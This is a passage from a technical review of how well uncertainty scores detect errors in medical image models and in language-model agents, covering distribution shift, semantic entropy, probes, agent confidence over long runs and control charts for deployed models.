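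The difference was largest among the images with the lowest uncertainty. The 5,000 lowest-ranked images included 8 errors when ranked by softmax confidence, 34 by the combination and 48 by distance. When 9,000 images were accepted, softmax confidence and the combination had almost the same number of errors. The experiment used a single training run and a very simple distance, so it doesn't rule out better versions of the distance or the combination.

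Jaeger and colleagues had already made a much broader comparison in 2022. They tested confidence scores from four research communities on six main image datasets, using two common types of image classifier, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The tests covered familiar images, artificially damaged images, new sub-types of known classes and entirely new classes. Plain softmax confidence, or its average over dropout passes, was best or close to best on all of these except new classes, and no elaborate score beat softmax confidence across the whole range.

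One of the datasets, CAMELYON, contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The table gives the AURC, the average failure rate among accepted images, for familiar data and the shifted test.

| Classifier and score | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, softmax | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Convolutional, softmax averaged over dropout | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| Convolutional, extra network trained to predict confidence | 0.5% | 13.2% |
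| Convolutional, learned option to abstain | 0.4% | 21.8% |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.01% | 6.3% |
| Transformer, softmax averaged over dropout | 0.005% | 30.4% |
| Transformer, distance from training features | 0.12% | 9.5% |

For each type of classifier, the method that scores best on familiar data scores worst on shifted data, so familiar-data scores would have been a poor basis for choosing a method. The increases in AURC may partly reflect lower accuracy, because AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

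The benchmark also uncovered a programming fault that can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Very high probabilities get rounded to exactly 1, which erases the order among the most confident cases. With standard 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of the transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 and lowered the failure AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. With 16-bit numbers, the AUROC fell to 0.69. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers or rescaling the network's outputs before applying softmax.

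When Traub and colleagues later ranked the scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the order changed substantially on five of the six datasets. Even so, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate scores rarely outperformed simple ones in careful evaluations. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best in every setting.

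Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, question the assumption that a single score should detect both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. They use a separate score and threshold for each, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. Using two scores clearly helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but helped only marginally when they were similar. One of their two measures uses the best pair of thresholds found on the test data, so two scores can't do worse than one on that measure. A hospital would have to set both thresholds before seeing its new cases.

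### At new hospitals and on new scanners

Some of the most encouraging results are for detecting errors in individual pixels. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* describes a network trained to outline blood vessels in photographs of the retina. On two other collections of photographs, its Dice score fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, but the AUROC for detecting wrong pixels barely changed, from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. The paper concludes that sending uncertain cases to a person stays reliable when it matters most. But most errors were at the edges of vessels, which are hard to outline in every collection, so the result is little evidence that uncertainty can identify the photographs with the worst outlines.

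The same limitation applies to *Modeling dose uncertainty in cone-beam computed tomography* by Hémon, Cubero and colleagues (2025). They trained a network to convert cone-beam CT into synthetic CT, and estimated its uncertainty from dropout and a learned variance. Within each patient, they correlated uncertainty with error across voxels. The Pearson correlation was 0.65 to 0.72 for patients at the training hospital and 0.60 to 0.68 at three hospitals the network had not seen.

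The second range comes from three patients, one per hospital. It suggests that the maps still show roughly where the errors are, but three patients are too few to show whether a patient with a worse synthetic CT gets a higher average uncertainty. Average uncertainty was significantly higher for these three outside patients than for those from the training hospital. An alarm threshold set at the training hospital might therefore flag nearly everyone elsewhere, even though the voxel correlations are almost as high there.

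#### Fifty patients with spinal tuberculosis

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, trained networks on MRI scans of 160 patients at one hospital and tested them on 50 patients at two others. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of 150 predictions, 30 dropout passes from each of five networks. On the external scans, uncertainty had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the pixel error rate (95% interval 0.63 to 0.82). The paper doesn't specify whether each data point is a pixel, a slice or a patient. The interval is far too wide for millions of independent pixels but close to what 50 to 100 data points would give, so each point is probably a patient or a group of slices.

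The relation with Dice was weaker, with average uncertainty explaining 42% of the variance across patients, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about −0.65. That is still useful at a new hospital, but the paper gives no correlation for the training hospital, so we can't tell whether the relation was stronger there.

Duan and colleagues also tested a threshold set at the training hospital. It flagged 84% of the external outlines with a Dice below 0.80 (interval 62% to 95%) and accepted 80% of the good ones. No whole number of failures among 50 patients gives the published 84.3%, so the figures may be averages over several models. It is also unclear whether the researchers fixed the 0-to-1 uncertainty scale before they saw the external scans. If they rescaled it on those scans, the threshold was partly adapted to the new hospitals.

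The study excluded 90 of the original 300 patients, including 34 with severe metal artefacts and 18 with very small lesions. A network is likely to fail on such scans, so the results provide little evidence of how the alarm would perform on them.

#### Chest X-rays in three places

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) make the most direct comparison between familiar and new data in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to recognise diseases on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Without retraining them, they then tested both models on X-rays from other NIH patients, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of an X-ray and a possible finding counts as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per model, most of them from the NIH. The convolutional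 network reported only 480 findings at Stanford and 1,160 in Hanoi. Between about a third and just over half of each model's reported findings were correct, depending on the site.

The confidence score was the margin, the distance between the model's output and its decision threshold. For the convolutional network's reported findings, the margin had a failure AUROC of 0.65 at the NIH, 0.61 at Stanford and 0.69 in Hanoi. Chance could move the Stanford value by about 0.05 because there were so few findings there. The margin therefore separated false findings from true ones about as well at the new hospitals as at the NIH, where it was already weak. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the findings reduced the share of false ones from 57% to 42%.

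Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions behind a decision, could reveal errors. They measured how strongly the highlighting was concentrated in the chest. For the convolutional network, this score detected errors no better than chance on images from the NIH and Stanford, with AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.49, but its AUROC reached 0.62 on images from Hanoi.

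Despite that result, the saliency score was not useful. At the NIH, among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. A detector that combined confidence and saliency learned this relation, but the relation was reversed in Hanoi, so adding the saliency score lowered the AUROC there by 0.023. Within a single type of finding, the saliency score was close to chance in both places, with median AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.53. Most of the reversal therefore probably came from a different mix of findings, which is the pooling problem described earlier.

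### How alarms miss failures

#### Every model has the same offset

Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts the true value plus a shared offset *b* plus its own random deviation with standard deviation *s*. A member's average squared error is then *b*² + *s*², but the members' disagreement measures only *s*², however many members there are. If *b* is 5 mm and *s* is 0.5 mm, the typical error is about ten times the spread.

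The chest X-ray models came close to this. At Stanford, both models' scores for oedema (fluid in the lungs) were too low for the thresholds set at the NIH. The convolutional network detected about one of the 121 cases and the transformer detected none. Both still ranked X-rays with oedema above those without it fairly well, with classification AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76. In an ensemble that compared yes-or-no answers, the two models would have given the same wrong answer in about 120 of the 121 cases, despite being built quite differently.

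Agreement between different images of the same patient has the same weakness. Hémon and colleagues, whose networks outline 126 structures, compared predictions on a CT and another type of scan of the same person. They point out that a method scores high on agreement if it makes the same mistake on both scans.

#### The training data have a blind spot

Those networks also show how a gap in the labels could spread to every member of an ensemble. Nobody had outlined all 126 structures on every training scan, so the researchers filled in the missing labels with older models' predictions, which people then reviewed. In one MRI collection, the reviewers had to edit the labels of 218 of the 374 scans, mostly because the predictions had left out structures.

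Without those corrections, networks trained on different selections of the scans could all have learned to leave out the same structures, and their disagreement would then have been low. If the test labels came from the same source, the omission wouldn't count as an error.

#### The input looks ordinary

Some shifts make an image obviously unusual. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, average dropout uncertainty perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar prostate scans, so an alarm could flag all of the unfamiliar ones.

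A photograph of an ape species missing from the training set is a harder case, because the image is sharp and well lit and the animal belongs to a known class. If the ape resembles the bears in the training set, the classifier may confidently classify it as a bear. Jaeger and colleagues tested such new sub-types on a large set of photographs. The average failure rate among accepted images rose from 0.2% to 10.5% with the transformer's softmax confidence, and from 0.5% to 15.9% with distance from the training features, a score designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. As with CAMELYON, lower accuracy may explain part of the increase.

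#### The score measures something other than error

A more accurate calculation can't fix an uncertainty score that measures the wrong thing. *Is Your Uncertainty Map Wrong, or Is Its Target?* (Ribas and Oliveras Tous, 2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Researchers can calculate the variance a model implies for each restored pixel from how much that pixel changes when the same pixel in the noisy image changes. The exact calculation takes so much computation that most researchers use an approximation. If the resulting uncertainty map ranks errors badly, they can't tell whether the problem is the approximation or the variance itself.

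Ribas and Oliveras Tous calculated the exact variance for six models on up to three sets of images per model, using 100 images for each of the 14 combinations. In four combinations, all involving real images, pixels with higher variance tended to have *smaller* errors, with rank correlations as low as −0.13. For one model, the correlation was −0.13 both on photographs from its training domain and on unrelated photographs, but +0.06 on images it had generated itself. Unfamiliar data therefore can't explain the negative correlation, and a test using only generated images would not have revealed it.

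An approximation using 200 random probes per image agreed with the exact ranking at 0.92 or better in every combination, so it also ranked errors backwards in the same four. A new method the researchers proposed ranked errors backwards on one model's real images too when it used 120 to 480 probes. With 30 probes, its maps were too noisy to show the reversal.

The offset formula suggests a possible explanation. A pixel with a variance of 1 and a systematic error of 3 has an average squared error of 10, while a pixel with a variance of 4 and no systematic error has an average squared error of 4, so ranking the two by variance puts them in the wrong order. The paper does not establish that this is the cause. The correlation of −0.13 within images is weak, and it doesn't show that whole images would be ranked backwards. On two medical tasks where the exact calculation was impossible, every estimate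 the researchers could compute correlated positively with error.

### Why some results look so much better

The table puts the main results on new data next to the familiar-data results where the studies give both.

| Study and score | What it ranks | New test data | Familiar result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* | Pixels | Two retinal collections | AUROC 0.85 | 0.85 and 0.84 |
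| Hémon and colleagues, synthetic CT | Voxels within a patient | 3 patients, 3 hospitals | Pearson 0.65–0.72 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Duan and colleagues | Probably patients or groups of slices | 50 patients, 2 hospitals | Not given | Spearman 0.74 |
| Hémon and colleagues, 126 structures | Outlined organs | New CT and MRI scans | Not given | AUROC 0.92–0.94 |
| Chapagai and colleagues, confidence | Reported findings | Stanford and Hanoi | AUROC 0.65 | 0.61 and 0.69 |
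| Chapagai and colleagues, saliency | Reported findings | Stanford and Hanoi | AUROC 0.48 | 0.49 and 0.62 |

The two studies in which the values barely changed rank points within images. Background is easy and edges are hard at any hospital, so an uncertainty map that separates the two will keep much of its correlation with error. This does not help an alarm that flags whole patients.

Differences in the task explain much of the gap between 0.94 for outlined organs and 0.61 for X-ray findings. Chance affects a single yes-or-no answer more than the Dice score of a whole organ. The X-ray test also looked only at findings the model had reported, so it left out the many easy cases in which a healthy X-ray gets a clear negative. When Chapagai and colleagues examined the findings the model had *not* reported, the convolutional network's margin did better, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.84. Noisy labels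 lower the NIH result, but they can't be the main reason the values are low, because panels of radiologists labelled the X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi.

"External" data can also differ from the training data by very different amounts. The new scans in the 126-structure study came from later additions to the TotalSegmentator collections, and earlier scans from those collections were in the training data. The networks had not seen the new scans, but the shift may have been mild. In *Validation of musculoskeletal segmentation model with uncertainty estimation*, hip-to-knee CT scans came from several manufacturers, and most outlines with low uncertainty were accurate. The shift was much larger in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Source Retinal Fluid Segmentation in OCT* (2026), where a network trained mostly on retinal scans from one make of scanner had an average Dice of only 0.166 on scans from another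 make. The uncertainty correlation was also weak for one type of fluid, which the paper attributes to a dataset with an especially large shift.

Only the X-ray study and the Jaeger benchmark compare the same scores for whole decisions on both familiar and new data. In the X-ray study, confidence kept its modest ranking ability at all three sites, but the saliency score changed direction. The NIH decision thresholds also failed for some findings. For segmentation, the pairwise Dice that Zenk and colleagues tested is a better starting point than an averaged pixel map, but a new hospital would still need its own labelled cases to set the threshold.

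## Evidence from language models and agents

A language model can answer a question in one reply or work as an agent, searching, running commands and reading the results over many steps. A case can therefore be one answer, one step or a whole run, and an uncertainty score that works for one may not work for the others.

Steps are the hardest to label. A search that finds nothing may be a mistake or a sensible way to rule something out, so researchers often label every step with the final outcome of its run. Even with good labels for each step, a run's reliability cannot be calculated by multiplying the confidence of its steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with a run of two steps that must both succeed. If both steps succeed only when the same coin flip lands heads, 50% is the correct confidence for each. The product is 25%, but the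 run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

### How the scores work

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities p that a model assigns to the tokens in its answer. Because it shrinks as answers get longer, many researchers use perplexity, which averages over the n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p)

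Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have a sequence probability of 0.68 and a perplexity of 1.13. A perplexity of 1 would mean complete certainty about every token. Both scores measure uncertainty about wording as well as content. For example, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the sequence probability and raises the perplexity even though both answers name the same city.

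Semantic entropy removes the differences in wording:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Give each group a probability p, either its share of the answers or a share weighted by sequence probability.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, in ten different wordings. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3.32 bits. Grouping by meaning gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits.

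Stated confidence is a number the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. It needs only one answer and no access to token probabilities, so it also works with models available only through a company's servers.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each layer. The usual linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Fitting the weights requires access to the model's internals and labelled cases, and what the probe detects depends on those labels.

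### When varied answers are all correct

Predicting errors from semantic entropy relies on the assumption that a model that can answer a question correctly will give the same answer each time. This assumption fails for questions with several correct answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Acceptable answers are 256, the total number of levels, and 21, the number of levels before the difficulty stops rising. If half of a model's answers are 256 and half are 21, the semantic entropy is 1 bit even though every answer is right. An error predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance of a wrong answer to this question.

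The researchers tested the effect of ambiguity on AmbigQA, a set of questions that people had marked as ambiguous or unambiguous. They sampled ten answers per question and measured how well uncertainty ranked error, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy scored 0.54 on the unambiguous questions and 0.30 on the ambiguous ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.68 and 0.46. Uncertainty still tracked error on ambiguous questions, but much less closely.

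Their remedy is to estimate how likely a question is to be ambiguous and use that estimate to weight two error predictors, one trained on ambiguous questions and one on the rest. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the overall score of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51. Using human ambiguity labels instead, which should be more accurate, raised it only to 0.47. The estimate also improved the ranking among the unambiguous questions from 0.54 to 0.59, whereas the human labels left it unchanged. The estimate must therefore contain other information about error, and only part of the gain comes from recognising ambiguity. The gains may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results.

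### When every answer has the same error

If all ten sampled answers about Australia's capital are "Sydney", semantic entropy is 0 and the alarm doesn't go off. More samples don't solve this, because they only give a better estimate of the model's distribution of answers. A model that answers "Sydney" 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving that answer in all ten samples, and at 99% the chance is about 90%. Sampling can reveal an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. Ensembles have the same limitation when all their members make the same mistake.

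Models can also assign near-certain token probabilities to wrong answers. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge whether robot arms had completed their tasks in 1,032 simulated videos, half of which showed failures. On the task of moving one object near another, Gemini gave its verdicts an average probability of 0.9999, but 44% of the videos it called successful were failures.

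The error ranged from 0 for a perfect assessment to 5 for the worst. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this error and the entropy of the model's verdict.

| Robot task | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Move near | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Pick up | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Put in | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Put on | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Gemini's correlations average 0.12 and GPT's average 0.09, so neither model has a clear advantage. Saurabh and colleagues describe Gemini's as more consistent because all four are positive and statistically significant, but the significance tests appear to count repeated runs as separate cases. The p-value for Gemini's "pick up" result implies about 3,000 data points, but there were only 396 videos of that task, each judged ten times. With 396 independent cases, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.05. Saurabh and colleagues consider both models' correlations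 too low to predict correctness.

### Detecting an error and predicting its effect

A probe could in principle find errors that don't show up in a model's answers. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* with arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. They replaced an intermediate result with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue. They used four small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) and ran Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning.

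Linear probes separated problems with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997, while scores computed from token probabilities reached 0.69 at best. The probes still had an AUROC above 0.91 on kinds of error left out of their training, so they had not simply memorised particular kinds. When the prompt asked for confidence, the models used almost only the two ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at either end.

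A planted error does not always spoil the final answer. The model may ignore the wrong number, or it might have failed without it. Goel and colleagues counted an answer as spoiled only if it was wrong with the planted error and right without it. Among problems with a planted error, the same probes performed at chance level in separating spoiled answers from the rest (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). A monitor built on these probes would flag nearly every problem with a planted error, but it would not show which errors spoiled the answer.

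The activations may still contain information about the final outcome. The researchers trained the probes to detect planted errors, then tested whether the probes' output also predicted spoiled answers. A probe trained on spoiled answers might do better, since the classifier that Mahato and Ren trained directly on a robot's failures did detect the steps just before a failure.

The test was also small. The published percentages are consistent with about 86 problems per condition, of which the models solved at most about 27 without a planted error. Only those problems could count as spoiled by the error, so chance could move one model's AUROC by 0.13 or more. The five results together are better evidence than any one of them because they all lie near 0.5.

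Acting on the probes' outputs also had mixed results. When the researchers had the models recompute the suspect step, the share of corrupted problems flagged fell from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe output worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers without making any correct answer wrong.

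### Early and late in an agent's run

An alarm could stop an agent before it wastes time or does damage, but only if the agent's uncertainty predicts failure early enough in the run. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied this in agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. They tested Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which range from 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at every step.

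At the end of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and question set. Perplexity was much less consistent. For Kimi K2.6, its AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for stated confidence. Comparing the answers from all eight attempts worked fairly well for the two models tested. A version of semantic entropy that counts answers reached 0.78 to 0.84, but stated confidence did better on every question set except Humanity's Last Exam and needed only one attempt.

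Halfway through a run, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60. Even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Combining five scores in a trained classifier did not help. A further problem for live monitoring is that nobody knows when a run is halfway through until it has ended.

The practical difference is larger than you would expect from the AUROCs. The table converts Li and colleagues' average precision and recall into approximate counts for 1,000 runs, of which 620 fail.

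| Alarm | Runs flagged | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, confidence below 80% | 565 | 384 | 181 |
| Halfway, confidence below 90% | 930 | 595 | 335 |
| At the end, confidence below 80% | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| At the end, confidence below 90% | 535 | 471 | 64 |

Halfway through, the 90% threshold catches nearly every failure only because it flags nearly every run.

#### Changes of direction

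Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. In one successful run, the agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches, then rose to 95% after it found the right person. The low values came from searches that the agent later abandoned.

Agents changed direction in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. These are probably underestimates, because the program that counted the changes relied on phrases such as "try a different approach" and missed about a quarter of those that people identified. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last change of direction and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. But the steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent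 has gathered more evidence, so the pattern doesn't prove that changing direction causes the weak early correlation.

Results from programming tasks fit the explanation. An agent that edits files can't abandon an approach as easily as one that only reads web pages, and Li and colleagues found fewer changes of direction on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.0. Stated confidence halfway through a task was also more informative.

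| Tasks and model | AUROC halfway | AUROC at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Web research, average of 15 combinations | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Programming, GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | 0.85 |

For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the AUROC was already 0.76 after a fifth of the run. The model's uncertainty may therefore have reflected how hard the task was, rather than mistakes as they happened.

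#### Restarting and intervening

An alarm at the end of a run can trigger another attempt, though it can't save the computation already used. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods. One pauses the agent to reconsider whenever its confidence drops below 80%. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90%, starts it again with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three question sets.

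Restarting is reasonable when the agent has only read web pages, but it may not reverse a payment or restore a deleted file. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to intervene should depend on how much the intervention would help, which can't be determined from risk alone. For example, an alarm based only on risk would respond the same way to two runs with a 70% chance of failure, even if one needs only a date that the user can supply and the other has already deleted the only copy of a file.

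### Conflicting results on long tasks

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *From Sequence to Structure* that ordinary uncertainty scores fail on long tasks. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a user and uses software tools. Stated confidence had an AUROC close to chance, at 0.485 on the airline tasks and 0.523 on the retail tasks. Sequence probability scored well below chance, at 0.205 and 0.301.

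The paper describes all four as close to random guessing, but an AUROC of 0.205 is far from random. The score ranked about 80% of failure-success pairs in the wrong order, so reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.795. In the paper's main comparison, sequence probability has an AUROC of 0.547 for the same model and benchmark. These results are hard to reconcile, though one possible explanation is that the first test reversed the score's sign. The low values are therefore not good evidence that sequence probability ranks failures and successes in the wrong order on long tasks.

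The main comparison suggests that how well sequence probability detects failure depends heavily on the model and the task. On GAIA, a set of general problem-solving tasks, its AUROC was 0.534 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.854 for Gemma4-26B. On terminal tasks, its AUROC for Gemma4-26B was 0.580.

Ma and colleagues propose a score that links each step to related earlier ones, such as a repeated action or a failed tool call, and carries their uncertainty forward. Its average AUROC over the three benchmarks was 0.656 for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 0.608 for the best alternative, and 0.645 for Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 0.629. These gains are modest, and both models' failures remain difficult to detect.

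### Calibration along a run

In long runs, pooling results across steps can also hide overconfidence. Suppose an agent states at every step that it is 50% confident the run will succeed. Of 100 runs that reach step 5, 60 eventually succeed. Of the 50 still going at step 30, only 15 do. Pooling the two checkpoints gives 75 successes in 150, which matches the stated 50%, even though the agent was underconfident by 10 percentage points at step 5 and overconfident by 20 at step 30.

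Lin and colleagues propose a protocol to expose this:

1. Fix the checkpoints in advance, without looking at the confidence scores.
2. At each checkpoint, record the agent's confidence and later the outcome of the whole run.
3. Group similar confidence values and compare the average confidence in each group with its success rate.
4. Repeat this separately for early and late checkpoints, and report how many runs reached each.
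5. Compare the agent's confidence with a simple baseline, such as one that uses only the step number.
6. Simulate a perfectly calibrated agent with the same number of runs at each checkpoint, to see how much miscalibration chance would produce.

The last step matters because few runs reach the late checkpoints. With such small groups, even a calibrated agent will appear miscalibrated at some checkpoint by chance. Lin and colleagues found that this effect explained most of the apparent difference between the worst checkpoint and the pooled result in their experiments.

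Three experiments covered four models and up to 50 steps. Pooling hid overconfidence at late checkpoints. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Such a baseline can do well because runs that are still going after many steps are often failing, and a timer could detect them without asking the model anything.

### Between tasks and within tasks

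As with scans pooled from several hospitals, an agent's uncertainty score may have a high AUROC because it identifies hard tasks rather than bad attempts at a given task. Such a score is enough to decide which tasks to give to a person, but not to choose the best of several attempts at one task.

The web-research results mostly compare attempts at different questions. With eight attempts at each of 200 BrowseComp questions and a success rate of 32%, fewer than 1% of all possible pairs of a failed and a successful attempt come from the same question. The high AUROC at the end of a run could therefore occur even if confidence ranked attempts at the same question no better than chance.

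Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates the two. The study used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, to predict whether it would complete a task. The model made six attempts at each training task and stated its confidence c at every step. Besides a reward for success, each step earned

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honest probabilities. If 20% of attempts succeed, always stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, while stating 50% earns 0.75 and stating 0% earns 0.80.

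The main test used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but because failed attempts last much longer, only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt. Over all steps, the step count alone therefore did at least as well as the trained model's confidence. To remove this advantage, Hathidara also looked at only the first three steps, where the step count has an AUROC of 0.5.

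| Comparison on ALFWorld | AUROC before training | AUROC after training, four reward variants |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The gain is in distinguishing between tasks. After training, the model's confidence at the first step already indicated which tasks it would probably fail, but it ranked attempts at the same task no better than chance. However, the between-task AUROC improved by more than chance would explain in only one of the four variants. A small improvement within tasks could also have gone unnoticed, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

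In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the same method did improve the ranking of attempts at one game. The AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but it did not rise over the whole attempt. So the ALFWorld result does not reflect a general limit on what a model can learn. In a limited test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, pooled AUROC on ALFWorld rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73.

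The trained confidence was still useful for choosing when to let the agent continue. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, without a loss in task success. Calibration also improved, with the average gap between confidence and success rate falling from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. This improvement is easier to achieve, and it came largely from the model learning that most of its steps belonged to failed attempts.

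### How reinforcement learning changes the scores

Reinforcement learning can improve one uncertainty score while making another worse. In a separate experiment, Hathidara trained the same 7B model on recorded attempts, rewarding it for matching the recorded actions and for predicting the outcome. Before training, the model's average token entropy predicted success better than its stated confidence on ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop (a simulated online shop), but after training, stated confidence was the better predictor on all three.

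The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop and from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld. The AUROC of token entropy ended at 0.43 on WebShop and 0.40 on TextWorld. Token entropy itself had fallen about sixfold as the model became more certain of its wording, and by the end was slightly lower on steps from failed attempts than on steps from successful ones.

Stated confidence seems to have improved because the model was rewarded for predicting the outcome. On WebShop, training with the task reward alone gave an AUROC of 0.56, while six different confidence rewards gave 0.82 to 0.88. The exact formula mattered little, and even a reward that doesn't encourage honest probabilities reached 0.84. These values pool different tasks and stages of an attempt, so they don't show that the model learned to recognise its bad attempts.

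Other training methods can have the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which training on human preferences made models less well calibrated. Although those models, like Qwen2.5-7B, are too old to show how training affects the newest ones, the studies show that an alarm can stop working when the model is retrained, even if the tasks stay the same. A developer who sets an alarm on token entropy should therefore retest it on labelled runs after each round of training.

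## Monitoring a deployed model when labels are missing

Alarms on single cases don't show whether a model has become less accurate overall since it was tested. Hospital staff can look for a decline by comparing the model's uncertainty on recent cases with its uncertainty during testing. This needs no labels, but higher uncertainty doesn't prove that errors have become more common.

### A control chart for flagged cases

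The simplest monitor counts how many cases the alarm flags. Suppose the usual share p is 23%, as it was for the ensemble in the radiation dose study. In a batch of n independent cases, the flagged share has a standard deviation of

√[p(1 − p)/n]

For 100 cases, the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points. A control chart plots the share for each batch against a limit three standard deviations above the usual value. Here the limit is about 36%. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces a share of 36% or more about once in 440 batches.

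Larger batches reveal smaller changes but take longer to collect. If the true share rises to 30%, a batch of 100 has about a 12% chance of reaching the limit. With batches of 1,000, the limit drops to 27% and the chance of reaching it is about 98%.

The formula fails if the cases aren't independent. The 23% refers to beam segments, and a plan has about 50 of them, so a batch of 100 segments may come from only two patients. If the flags within a plan have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 21 percentage points instead of 4. The hospital should therefore count plans instead of segments, for instance plans with more than a set number of flagged segments.

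The chart also needs a baseline. Hospitals usually can't get the training data of a commercial product, so *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) proposes using early data from deployment, on which the model performs as expected. Someone has to confirm that performance with labels, because otherwise the baseline could come from a model that was already performing badly.

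### What a rise can mean

A batch may exceed the limit because it contains harder cases. Suppose 43% of a clinic's plans are head-and-neck and the rest are prostate. If the alarm flags 40% of head-and-neck plans and 10% of prostate plans, it flags 23% overall. If the clinic then takes over another hospital's head-and-neck patients and their share rises to 87%, the alarm flags 36% of plans, although the model is as good as before on each type. More plans probably do fail, but retraining may not be the right response. Separate charts for the two types would show no change in either flag rate.

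A new scanner setting can also raise uncertainty much more than error, as blur did in the brain-tumour experiment.

An update to the model or the surrounding software could also be the cause. Staff can check for this by running the same set of old scans through the system every week. If the results change, the software has changed; otherwise, the incoming cases are probably the cause.

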